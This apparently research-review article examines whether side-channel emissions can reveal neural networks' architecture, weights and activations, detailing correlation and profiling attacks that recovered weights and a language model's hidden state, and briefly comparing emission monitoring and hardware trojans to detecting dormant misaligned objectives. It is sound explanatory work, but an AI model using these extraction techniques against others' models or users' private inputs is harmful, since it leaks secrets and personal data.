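# Hardware-level interpretability of AI systems: whether it can scale to large models

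## What it means to interpret a neural network from its hardware

Hardware-level interpretability tries to learn what a neural network computes from physical measurements of the chip that runs it, such as the electromagnetic field above the chip or the power it draws. Like other interpretability research, it studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, but it uses instruments from hardware security, where engineers measure the same signals because they can reveal secret keys and private data. Researchers have recovered a good deal of information this way from small networks on simple chips. It is still an open question whether they could recover as much from the large language models that run in data centres, and the answer depends on what one hopes to recover and what one means by scale.

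### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its input, such as a picture or a sentence, is converted to a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the products. With three inputs it computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + b, where b is another fixed number, and then applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input. The number, type and size of the layers make up the network's architecture.

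A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of activations for each token, called the hidden state, and it uses the hidden state at the last layer to score the possible next tokens. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, write this step as z = Wh. In the model they studied, LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion weights, h is a list of 2,048 numbers and W is a table of weights with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The result, z, contains a score for every token, and the program picks the next token from these scores. Anything the model has computed from the prompt can affect that choice only through the 2,048 numbers in h.

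Interpretability researchers normally have software access, which means they can copy weights and activations exactly from the running program, as often as they like. They can train a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Some of these directions match a property that a person can name, which researchers call a feature.

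Software access also lets researchers write to the program's memory, which matters more for explanation than reading it. A coil above a chip can only read, more or less well. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote to the memory of models that compress part of a conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers. They built pairs of conversations with the same public text but different private rules, then moved the block from one conversation into the other before the next question arrived. They left the model's separate record of past tokens in place. The margin between the two competing answers changed. As a control, they copied a conversation's own block back into it. This kind of experiment shows that the stored numbers help to cause the answer, while a classifier could only have shown that the numbers contain information about the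 answer.

### Why a chip gives off a signal

A digital chip consists of transistors that act as switches, joined by wires that sit at either a high or a low voltage. A wire at high voltage holds a small electric charge. To raise a wire from low to high the chip must draw that charge from its power supply, so switching costs brief pulses of current. Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*, give the relation for the total:

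I(t) = C × V × f × D(t) / 2

Here I is the dynamic current, the part of the chip's current that comes from switching. C is the capacitance of the wires in use, or the charge they hold per volt, and V is the supply voltage, so C × V is the charge needed to raise all of those wires at once. The clock frequency f is the number of steps the chip takes each second, and the transition rate D(t) is the share of the wires that change state at a step. The division by two fits the fact that a wire draws charge from the supply only when its voltage rises. Multiplying the current by the voltage gives the power. *ClawGuard* (2026), a study of emissions from computers that run AI agents, writes this as P ≈ α × C × V² × f, with a switching-activity factor α in place of D/2.

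D(t) is the term that makes interpretation conceivable, because it depends on the data as well as the operation. If a chip overwrites the eight bits 00000000 with 11111111, eight wires change state. If the new value is 00000001, only one wire changes and the pulse is smaller. A leakage model is a formula that predicts the signal from such counts. But writing 10000000 also changes one wire, so a measurement of the total current would not distinguish it from 00000001. D(t) also combines everything that switches at that moment, whether or not it is of interest.

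A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in a nearby loop of wire, so a small loop over the chip can serve as a probe. *ClawGuard* describes how the currents also spread into the circuit board, power lines, memory connections and attached cables, which then act as unintended antennas. Some of the radiation consists of carrier waves, which repeat at a steady rate. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* lists memory clocks, voltage regulators and the circuits that refresh memory as sources of these waves, which begin to fluctuate once a graphics processor (GPU) starts to run a model.

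The kind of electromagnetic signal a sensor receives depends on its distance from the source. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) puts the conventional boundary between the near field and the far field at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a source ten centimetres across that radiates at one gigahertz, the boundary is about seven centimetres away. The researchers measured in both regions, with a probe at the surface of one GPU and an antenna one metre from another GPU, behind glass.

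Security researchers call a physical by-product of this kind a side channel. Power draw and running time are side channels too. Measuring a side channel doesn't always require a probe; for one of their experiments, Fu and colleagues used only the power readings reported by an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. A trace is the series of samples from one run of a computation. Leakage means that the trace depends statistically on the data or the operations.

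A trace from Luo and colleagues shows how much an observer can sometimes see by eye. They ran one layer of an image network on a reconfigurable chip, took a billion samples per second and averaged 50 runs on identical input to reduce noise. The trace showed groups of spikes separated by pauses. The number of spikes in each group equalled the number of input channels in the layer divided by the number the chip handled at once. The layer had 256 channels and the chip handled 16 at a time, so the formula gives 16 spikes. An observer who knows the chip can therefore infer the number of channels from the spikes. But when the program that mapped the network onto the chip was changed to split the same layer into two blocks, the formula gave 8, even though the network was the same.

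### A ladder of recoverable things

"Reading a network from its hardware" can mean at least six things, in rising order of ambition:

1. which program is running;
2. the architecture of the network;
3. its weights;
4. its activations for one particular input;
5. the features that those activations represent;
6. a causal explanation of a decision, that is, which features produced it, in the sense that changing them would have changed the outcome.

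Identifying which program is running requires the least detailed measurement. *ClawGuard*, for example, uses a passive receiver outside the computer to look for signs that someone has hijacked an AI agent's workflow. Identifying a network's architecture requires somewhat more detail, but layers of different types and sizes load the hardware differently, sometimes in ways that a coarse measurement can detect. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered network structure from the magnetic signal of a GPU, and Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) reports that a system called ModelSpy inferred layer configurations from up to six metres away.

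Part of such a result comes from prior knowledge, though. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the field, note that the methods for recovering an architecture assume a common design and search among the usual options. When they recorded a layer with an unusual 1×4 filter and one with an ordinary 2×2 filter, the traces looked much alike. The timing differed slightly, but an observer would have had to know to look for that.

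Horvath and colleagues targeted weights by attacking the Tensor Cores of a small Nvidia GPU, the units that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern networks. The GPU ran a two-layer image network with 32 filters of 3×3 weights in each layer. They also offer an exploratory analysis and a proof of concept for the weights of a language model. Alhalawani and colleagues used emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, to estimate activations, specifically the final hidden state of LLaMA-3.2-1B. Their estimates were good enough to identify the next token in most cases when it was one of the fifty words in their training recordings.

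Fu and colleagues used power measurements to infer private facts about a user from a test board and a user's age from the A100. These facts are close to features, but the researchers chose the labels in advance and trained a predictor for each. Predicting age from power draw does not show that the model represents age as a feature, let alone that age affected an answer. Their evidence on causes came from the software experiment with the transplanted block.

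Success at one level does not imply success at the next, partly because each method assumes information from other levels. *Kraken* assumes known inputs when it recovers weights. The recovery of the hidden state needed software copies of that state for training, and used the model's public weights to convert the estimate into a token. Weights are also the same on every run, so an observer can combine runs on thousands of different inputs to estimate one. The activations for a given prompt exist only while the model processes that prompt, so averaging them requires repeating the same computation. Finally, explaining activations is difficult even for researchers with perfect software copies, so better probes would not remove that difficulty.

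A developer auditing its own model already has the architecture and weights, so it does not need to recover them from the hardware and can start with the activations. If it also has the exact input, it can usually recompute the activations in software, more cheaply and far more accurately than any coil could measure them. Physical measurement is useful when the auditor cannot obtain the software record or has reason to doubt it.

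### Three axes of scale

A method that works on a small network may fail to scale in more than one way, most obviously with model size. The image network in *Kraken* had two layers. LLaMA-3.2-1B has sixteen layers and a billion weights, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Fu and colleagues cite as a representative large release, has 397 billion weights. More weights mean more computation behind each output and more quantities to tell apart.

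Traces are harder to read on more complex chips. A microcontroller does roughly one thing at a time, and on weak processors an observer can count a network's layers in the trace. According to the review by Horváth and colleagues, this is often impossible on GPUs and reconfigurable chips because so much happens in parallel. Even the small GPU in *Kraken* has eight working multiprocessors, each able to run hundreds of threads in groups of 32.

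The remaining axis is the number of deployments. A decoder trained on one board must also work on another board of the same type, on another day, at another clock speed and after a software update. The review lists access to a profiling device identical to the target as a standard assumption of the field. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz for their recordings, and they name shifting frequencies and differences between sessions as obstacles outside the laboratory. The trace whose spikes halved when the software split a layer differently is another example of variation between deployments.

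The axes tend to vary together. Large models run on highly parallel chips, usually many at once, and operators update the software often. If a reading of a large model failed, we therefore could not tell from that failure alone which axis caused it, or whether better engineering could fix it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all the evidence comes from security research. The table of prior work in the review by Horváth and colleagues has 27 entries, sorted by whether the researchers set out to recover the architecture, weights or input. All the targets are relatively simple networks, mostly for images, and none is a language model. Only six entries concern GPUs. Later work has examined language models, including the studies of hidden states and private facts above, but no published study appears to have explained a large model's decision from its emissions.

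Such results need careful interpretation because security researchers set the bar at the point where a secret becomes unsafe. Fu and colleagues count an inference as disclosure when a statistical test shows that it beats a baseline that uses only the training labels. That standard is right for privacy but far too low for explanation, since a guess about a model's reasons that does slightly better than chance is of little use. However, attackers often face handicaps that a cooperative auditor would not, such as distance or the lack of a signal that marks where a computation begins, so an auditor might be able to do more than attackers have managed.

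A similar-sounding line of work, which includes *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025), instead applies interpretability methods to the network that decodes the traces. The emissions are only the input to this decoder, which runs in ordinary software.

### The analogy with emission monitoring

On his personal research page, Luong Nguyen, an engineer with a doctorate from the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares monitoring a processor through its emissions with mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a neural network's behaviour. He suggests that both involve learning to read internal activity well enough to notice when a system does something it should not. Nguyen co-authored *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019), which trained neural networks on the emissions of embedded processors to distinguish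 normal from compromised execution, including kinds of attack the networks had not seen before. The monitor sits outside the processor, where malicious software cannot reach it.

Nguyen's page draws a second parallel, with hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits that lie dormant during testing. In *Creating a backscattering side channel to enable detection of dormant hardware trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) sent a signal at the chip and looked for signs of structural differences in the reflection, so they could detect a trojan without activating it. Nguyen compares the dormant circuit to a misaligned objective that ordinary evaluation never triggers, and describes sparse autoencoders as a kind of "side channel" into a network.

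The comparison is a good reason to do research, but Nguyen reports no experiment that supports it. *IDEA* is on the lowest rung of the ladder, since it tests whether a processor is running what it normally runs. The parallel with trojans is even weaker at the hardware level. A trojan is a piece of circuitry, so it changes the chip even if it never activates. A dormant tendency in a neural network is stored in the weights and leaves the circuits unchanged, since the same transistors multiply both harmless and harmful weights.

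## How a signal becomes knowledge of a small network

The simplest way to learn from a trace is to look at it. Someone with a rough idea of the program can see from one or a few traces which operations a chip carried out and how many times. Finer details, such as the value of a weight, usually require statistics over many traces. Researchers find these details either by correlating the traces with predictions or by training a model on labelled recordings.

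### Visual inspection

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *CSI Neural Network* (2018). They opened the package of an ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller, and held a small probe over the chip while it ran networks of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. One network had a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of six units, and an observer can count all six in the trace. The chip computes one unit at a time, performing a run of multiplications and then the activation function, a simple function applied to the unit's sum. Multiplications and activation functions look quite different in the trace, so each unit appears as one repetition of a pattern.

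The running time of the activation function also helps to identify it. Batina and colleagues took 2,000 measurements of each of four common functions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, took at least 724 microseconds. Sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped curves, averaged 189 and 185 microseconds. These two are hard to tell apart by their averages, but their running times vary with the input in different ways.

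Inspection was less useful for finding the boundaries between layers, because every layer repeats the same pattern. In a network with hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 units, the researchers could see all sixteen units but could place the boundaries only with low confidence, so they had to use correlation instead.

The method also depends on slow chips and naive programs. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) reports that it was "hardly feasible" on a Cortex-M7, a more powerful 32-bit microcontroller. This chip has a dedicated circuit that multiplies two floating-point numbers in one clock cycle, and the researchers wrote ReLU so that its running time varied by less than a cycle. They assumed that an observer already knew the architecture and could use a copy of the device to find roughly where each operation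 fell in the trace.

### Correlation with predicted signals

Researchers can recover a weight by testing every value it might have. Suppose the chip multiplies a known input by an unknown weight. For each possible weight, researchers compute the product and predict how strong a signal the chip would emit when storing it. They repeat this for many inputs and keep the weight whose predictions correlate most strongly with the measured signals.

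The predictions come from a leakage model. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits in which they differ, so it predicts how many wires change state when one value replaces the other. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of ones in it, which is its Hamming distance from a row of zeros. Batina and colleagues used the Hamming weight because their microcontroller resets its data bus, the wires that carry values to and from memory, before every instruction. They note that the Hamming distance is the usual choice for GPUs and reconfigurable chips.

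Pearson's correlation coefficient measures the agreement between predictions and measurements:

ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here hᵢ is the prediction for the i-th input, tᵢ is the measurement, and a bar marks an average. The coefficient is 1 if the measurements lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the predictions, and close to 0 if the two have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on scale or offset, so researchers don't need to know how many volts correspond to one bit.

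In an invented example, a two-bit weight can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and its true value is 3. The known inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. For the input 5, the four candidate weights give the products 0, 5, 10 and 15, which are 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111 in binary. The predicted signal is the number of 1s in each product, so the predictions are 0, 2, 2 and 4.

| Known input | Measured signal | Prediction if w = 0 | if w = 1 | if w = 2 | if w = 3 |
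|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation | | undefined | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

The correct candidate has the best score by a wide margin. But candidates 1 and 2 have the same score, and would for any inputs, because doubling a binary number shifts its ones to the left without changing how many there are. If the true weight were 2, no number of traces would separate it from 1 under this leakage model, though another model might. For example, if the chip writes the product over the input in the same register (a small store inside the processor), the Hamming distance is always 0 for a weight of 1, but 2, 2, 4 and 2 for a weight of 2. An observer therefore needs to know how the chip works as well as measure it.

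A real trace has many samples, so researchers compute the correlation at each one and look for a peak. A real weight also has over four billion possible values, because the microcontroller networks stored weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and 23 for the fraction (which sets the digits). Batina and colleagues reduced the candidates by assuming that the weight lay between −5 and 5 and trying values 0.01 apart. They also worked on each weight's 32 bits one byte at a time. With 1,000 traces per case, they recovered weights to roughly two decimal places. In one case the best candidate was 0.890625 and the true weight was 0.89. The method also worked on a Cortex-M3, a 32-bit microcontroller, with about twice as many measurements.

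Once the researchers had a layer's weights and activation function, they could compute its outputs and use them as the known inputs to the next layer. This also let them find the layer boundaries. They tried to recover a unit's weights twice, first assuming that it belonged to the current layer and then that it belonged to the next. The wrong assumption gives a lower correlation because it supplies the wrong inputs.

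*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the work, added convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. According to Joud and colleagues, the recovered copy of a network for handwritten digits differed in accuracy from the original by 0.01%, with an average weight error of 0.0025. For a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, the difference in accuracy was 0.36%.

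Joud and colleagues sought the exact weights by narrowing the search in stages. They first tried the 65,536 combinations of the exponent and the top eight fraction bits, excluding implausible values, and kept the best few candidates. They then searched smaller and smaller intervals around these, using all 32 bits. For a single multiplication on the Cortex-M7, they recorded 150,000 traces, averaged them down to 3,000 and recovered the weight with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Within a unit, they predicted the running sum after each multiplication, as Horvath and colleagues later did with partial sums on a GPU. In a network with five hidden layers and 64 weights, they recovered 61 weights to within 10⁻⁷, and the largest error for any weight was about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

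But this network was untrained and had only positive weights and no biases (a bias is the fixed number b that a unit adds to its sum). Negative weights are harder because the outputs of ReLU are never negative. Each product therefore has the same sign as its weight for every input, and because that sign never varies, correlation cannot reveal it. The researchers instead inferred relative signs from whether the running sum grew or shrank in size. In simulations with little noise, they got 91.6% of the signs right, but they got every sign in a unit right only 78.8% of the time.

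Biases were harder to recover than weights. The chip adds a bias instead of multiplying it by an input, and in floating-point arithmetic, adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. In another simulation, Joud and colleagues recovered 96.8% of weights to within 0.001 but only 35.8% of biases, counting only values whose sign they had recovered correctly. They left the problem for future work. It is serious because a wrong bias makes the unit's output wrong, and the recovery of the next layer treats that output as known.

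Other methods have done better with biases. Joud and colleagues cite a timing study on an x86 processor, the type found in most desktop computers, that recovered both the weights and the biases of a four-layer network. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) also cites work that extracted biases by correlation. The failure on the Cortex-M7 therefore seems to be due to the procedure used, rather than a lack of information about the biases in the emissions.

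Correlation can also recover an unknown input when the weights are known, in which case each candidate is a possible input. This is more useful to an auditor, but averaging over runs doesn't help when the input changes each time. Batina and colleagues instead used the fact that a fully connected layer multiplies the same input by many different weights. They cut a single trace into pieces, one for each multiplication, and treated the pieces as separate measurements. About 20 multiplications were enough to recover an input reliably. A wider layer therefore makes the inputs easier to recover on a chip that performs its multiplications one after another.

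### Profiling

Correlation needs a formula for the signal. In profiling, researchers replace all or part of that formula with traces recorded from a device they control. They label each trace with the quantity they want to recover, fit a statistical model to the labelled traces, and apply the model to new, unlabelled traces.

The older form of profiling uses templates. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recorded the power draw of a Cortex-M4 microcontroller 50,000 times with known weights. They sorted the traces by the Hamming weight of the product and fitted a normal distribution to each group, which describes its average trace and how the traces vary around it. To test a candidate weight w on new traces, they worked out which group cᵢ each trace tᵢ ought to belong to and how probable the trace would be in that group. They then added up the logarithms:

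L(w) = Σ log p(tᵢ | cᵢ(w))

The method selects the candidate with the largest total. In a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, it identified all 32 bits of one weight in 99% of trials with 171 new traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

This is a clear advance in precision, but the conditions were favorable. The weight was the first in the network, so the researchers could choose the number it multiplied. They set the biases to zero and used the same board for profiling and testing. The program also did each multiplication in software, over many instructions, even though the chip has a circuit for it.

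Profiling can recover an architecture from a far coarser signal. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, researchers at Columbia University and Adobe placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor beside the power cable of a GPU and took 47,000 samples a second. At this rate, the signal reflects the kind of operation the GPU is performing, but the values being processed have no visible effect on it. Each operation runs as a separate kernel, and the GPU idles briefly between kernels, so the signal drops sharply at each boundary.

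The researchers recorded 500 networks whose operations they knew and trained a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, to label each sample with the operation that produced it. It labelled 96.8% of samples correctly on an Nvidia Titan V. Most of its mistakes were on short or rare operations. Only 37% of the samples it labelled as average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values, came from that operation. Other networks estimated the dimensions of each layer, and an optimisation step adjusted these estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

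The test set had 64 networks with up to 514 operations each. The researchers recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of them. Across all 64, the recovered sequences needed an average of 0.118 corrections (operations added, removed or changed) per operation in the original network. The 40 exact recoveries needed none, so the other 24 must have averaged nearly one correction for every three operations.

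This 2021 result is still impressive because it recovered a network's architecture from one recording, but it reveals little about what a network has learned. The researchers had to train the rebuilt networks from scratch because the signal contained no usable trace of the weights. They also found that a designer could mislead the method by adding operations whose results are discarded. Their classifier labelled these operations correctly, but nothing in the signal showed that their results went unused. This is a considerable gap for interpretability, because an explanation depends on which results the network uses.

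*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) used profiling to learn about the input. Its method, ScaAR, uses a small convolutional network to predict the class of an image, such as "dog", from the emissions of a chip that is processing it. ScaAR doesn't require knowing the target's weights or architecture. For most image sets, the team recorded 10,000 labelled traces, one per image and without averaging, and kept a tenth of them for testing. The targets were the ZCU104, a board with a reconfigurable chip set up as a neural-network accelerator, and a Raspberry Pi 3 B, which the team slowed to 600 MHz to suit their oscilloscope.

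Each image set had ten classes, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. The table compares the decoder's accuracy with the accuracy Liu and colleagues report for the target network.

| Chip | Target network | Images | Network's accuracy (%) | Decoder's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | Five-layer fully connected | Handwritten digits | 84.2 | 45.6 |
| ZCU104 | Five-layer fully connected | Small photographs | 54.3 | 54.7 |
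| ZCU104 | CNN3 | Handwritten digits | 98.8 | 80.0 |
| ZCU104 | LeNet5 | Handwritten digits | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | Small photographs | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| ZCU104 | SqueezeNet | ImageNet photographs | 58.1 | 64.5 |
| Raspberry Pi 3 B | LeNet5 | Small photographs | 72.4 | 96.3 |

In half of the rows, the decoder was right more often than the network, so something in the trace other than the network's answer must indicate the class. This could be a real effect of the computation or an accident of the recording, such as a slow temperature drift that happens to line up with the labels. As a control, Liu and colleagues recorded an untrained version of CNN3 processing handwritten digits, and the decoder could not predict the class. That makes an accident unlikely for this network, but they did not run this control on the Raspberry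 Pi, where the gap was largest.

### Testing for leakage

Researchers often check whether a trace depends on the data at all before they try to recover anything. The standard check uses Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups. They record one group of traces with the same input every time and another with random inputs. Then they compute, at every sample in the trace,

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

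This is the form used in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a study of a small Google accelerator for neural networks. μ is the average signal, σ² is its variance and N is the number of traces. f marks fixed inputs and r marks random ones. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. *POLARIS* (2025) explains that this threshold is used because, with enough traces, a sample that did not depend on the data would cross it less than once in 100,000 times.

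Passing the threshold does not mean that an observer can read a value. Suppose the two averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 5,000 traces in each group, t = 0.1/√(2/5,000) = 5, which counts as leakage. But an observer using that sample alone from a single new trace would guess the trace's group correctly only about 52% of the time. More traces would raise t, which grows with the square root of their number, but would not make any one trace easier to classify. *Rosita* (2019), a study of leakage from encryption software, also warns that a positive result is little indication of whether anyone could exploit the leakage.

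Long traces also produce false alarms. Even at a rate of one in 100,000 samples, a trace with ten million samples could cross the threshold a hundred times by chance. Some of the neural network traces that Liu and colleagues recorded had tens of millions of samples. *Rosita++* (2021) describes a proposal to raise the threshold as the number of samples grows.

A negative result isn't conclusive either. The t-test compares only averages, and data can change the shape of a distribution without changing its average. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) applied both the t-test and the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions, to neural-network traces. With about 20,000 or more traces per group, the Anderson–Darling test consistently found leakage, while the t-test result mostly hovered around its threshold even at 25,000.

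Liu and colleagues used the t-test to compare traces from one image class with those from the others, and found the clearest difference near the first convolution. They also used it to tell two tokens apart in a small language model. In both cases the test shows that the groups differ on average. The accuracies in the table are much stronger evidence, because the decoder had to identify the class of each new image from one trace.

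### From input classes to features

Architecture and input class have been the easiest things to recover from small systems. After profiling, one trace was often enough for either. Individual weights took between hundreds and many thousands of traces each, not counting any used for profiling. Part of the reason is that the tasks require different amounts of information. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes about 3.3 bits, while an exact floating-point weight has 32. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) also observe in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that a network may have millions or billions of weights, whereas a cryptographic key is short.

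None of these experiments recovered a feature. ScaAR comes closest, since "dog" is a property that a network might represent. But the t-test and a separate analysis of which parts of the trace the decoder relied on both pointed to the first convolution, and the first layer of an image network typically responds to edges and patches of colour. If the useful signal comes from there, the decoder is probably recognising the dog from these patterns itself, rather than detecting the network's representation of a dog.

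The control with the untrained network complicates this explanation. An untrained first layer also transforms the image, yet the decoder could not recover the class from its emissions. Training must therefore have changed the emissions in a way that made the classes easier to separate. The experiment cannot identify what changed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify which operation leaked because the accelerator's design is confidential.

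A decoder trained on class labels can only return class labels. To recover a feature the same way, researchers would have to label each profiling trace with the strength of that feature. They would therefore need software access to at least one copy of the network before they could recover the feature from another copy without such access.

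## The closest test so far: reading a language model's hidden state

In the experiments on small networks, a decoder could return only the few labels that researchers had chosen for it, such as "dog". Alhalawani and colleagues instead used a language model's final hidden state as the label. They ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, copied the hidden state in software, and trained a neural network to estimate all 2,048 numbers in it from the board's emissions. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to measuring a language model's activations from outside the chip. Liu and colleagues had earlier recorded emissions from the same type of board running a smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B. Longer outputs gave longer traces, but apart from the t-test on two tokens, they did not try to identify a token from its trace.

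### The last matrix multiplication

A trace of the running model begins with one long block, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once and computes the first output token, followed by a shorter block for each later token. At a higher sampling rate, each short block shows the model's steps in order. The model looks up the current token, runs sixteen layers, rescales the final hidden state, and scores the vocabulary by computing z = Wh.

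The researchers chose this last multiplication as their target. The score of token i is

zᵢ = wᵢ,₁h₁ + wᵢ,₂h₂ + … + wᵢ,₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈

and the chip computes such a sum for each of the 128,256 rows of W, which takes about 263 million multiplications. At the clock speed they set, this lasted 22.5 milliseconds. The work is also regular, since the program goes through the same weights in the same memory layout for every token. Most importantly, the hidden state stays fixed while the weights change. Each number in h takes part in 128,256 multiplications, so it affects the emissions again and again. Batina and colleagues relied on the same kind of repetition to recover an input from a single trace, although their microcontroller did its multiplications one by one, and each sample from the Raspberry Pi covers more than twenty on average.

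The chip reuses a hidden state most often when multiplying it by W, which holds over a fifth of the model's weights. The remaining weights are spread across sixteen layers, each with several smaller matrices, so the chip reuses a hidden state from the middle of the model far less often.

### Identifying one of fifty words

In the main experiment, every prompt followed one template, which told the model to say only "hello" and one keyword. The 50 keywords, such as "cancer" and "depression", concerned health and privacy, and the keyword was always the second token of the reply. The researchers recorded 2,415 traces for each keyword, or 120,750 in all, with a probe on the underside of the board, opposite the processor. Their own program ran the model and sent a signal through one of the board's pins, which let them cut out the 22.5-millisecond window exactly. Each window contained about 11.25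 million samples. They trained the decoder on 70% of the traces, used 15% to choose among versions of it, and kept 15% for the final test.

The decoder had to identify the keyword from one trace. Networks that took the raw samples as input were right only 5 to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Larger networks did no better, even with 1.16 billion weights. The researchers then converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and shrank it to 256 by 256 pixels. A ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, identified the keyword from these images with 97.2% accuracy.

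A spectrogram contains nothing that the raw trace lacks, so the raw-trace networks must have failed because of how they processed the signal. Size probably explains part of the difference, as the trace has about 170 times as many values as the image. Pretraining on photographs also helped. In a pilot with 30 words, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 98%, while the best network without pretraining reached 24%. Pretrained networks could still be sensitive to image size. ResNet-50, a larger one, fell from 98% to 68% when the images grew from 224 to 256 pixels a side. Because such small choices can change the result this much, a failed reading is weak evidence that the emissions lack the information, whether on this model or a larger one.

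To find out which part of the signal the decoder used, the researchers divided the spectrogram into a six-by-six grid and covered one tile at a time. Covering a single tile in the middle third of the window and below 150 MHz could reduce accuracy to almost zero. Tiles at the beginning and end mattered little. The researchers matched the middle of the window to the multiplications, the beginning to scheduling and loading weights, and the end to converting the results back from integers. Since 150 MHz is a tenth of the processor's clock rate, the decoder was using patterns that lasted ten clock cycles or more, rather than individual multiplications.

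The size of the drop is puzzling, because the other tiles should partly make up for a missing one if the same hidden state shapes the emissions throughout the multiplication. Perhaps the decoder failed because it had never been trained on a spectrogram with a gap.

### Estimating the hidden state

When the researchers tested the classifier on medical words outside the 50 it had been trained on, it was often as confident as it was on familiar ones. So they trained another decoder to output ĥ, an estimate of the hidden state. Ordinary software then computed Wĥ from the model's public weights and ranked the whole vocabulary. On new traces of the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time.

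This decoder needed more training data than the classifier. The table gives the share of test traces on which each ranked the correct word first.

| Training traces per word | Classifier, among 50 words (%) | State estimate, among 128,256 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 93.8 | 64.6 |
| 1,000 | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.2 | 94.3 |

The state estimates were useless with 12,500 recordings in total and fairly good with 25,000. Once trained, the decoder needed only one trace for each new token.

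The 94.3% result came from a narrower task than picking one token out of 128,256. The researchers note that the same word in the same template always gives the same hidden state. The main recordings used one template, so all 120,750 traces came from just 50 hidden states, and the same 50 appeared in training and testing. A decoder could succeed by recognising the word and reproducing the vector it had learned for it, because multiplying that vector by W would put the correct token first. The result therefore does not show that the decoder can measure a hidden state that was not in its training data.

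### Why a similar vector can be the wrong one

Researchers often judge an estimated vector by its cosine similarity to the true one:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores length, which is reasonable here because doubling h doubles every token's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Alhalawani and colleagues trained their first state decoder to maximise this similarity.

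Hidden states are difficult to read because they resemble one another whatever the language model's next word is. The researchers measured this on 849 true states, copied in software while the model produced the 50 words in response to 17 differently phrased prompts. The mean similarity was 0.82 for the same word in different prompts, 0.71 for different words in the same prompt, and 0.60 when both the word and the prompt differed.

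A decoder that ignored the trace could therefore score well. Suppose it always returned the average of the 50 states for one prompt, after scaling each to the same length. If different words have a mean similarity of 0.71, the average similarity between this output and the true state is

√((1 + 49 × 0.71) / 50) ≈ 0.85

This is higher than the 0.82 between two true states for the same word, yet the output contains no information about which word the model produced.

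*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) addresses a similar problem by subtracting a baseline, the average similarity of randomly chosen words. If that baseline were 0.99, two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 would be less alike than the average random pair. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces the high similarities to a few "rogue" dimensions, which dominate the comparison between any two tokens. An estimate that got those few dimensions right could therefore score a high similarity even if most of the others were wrong.

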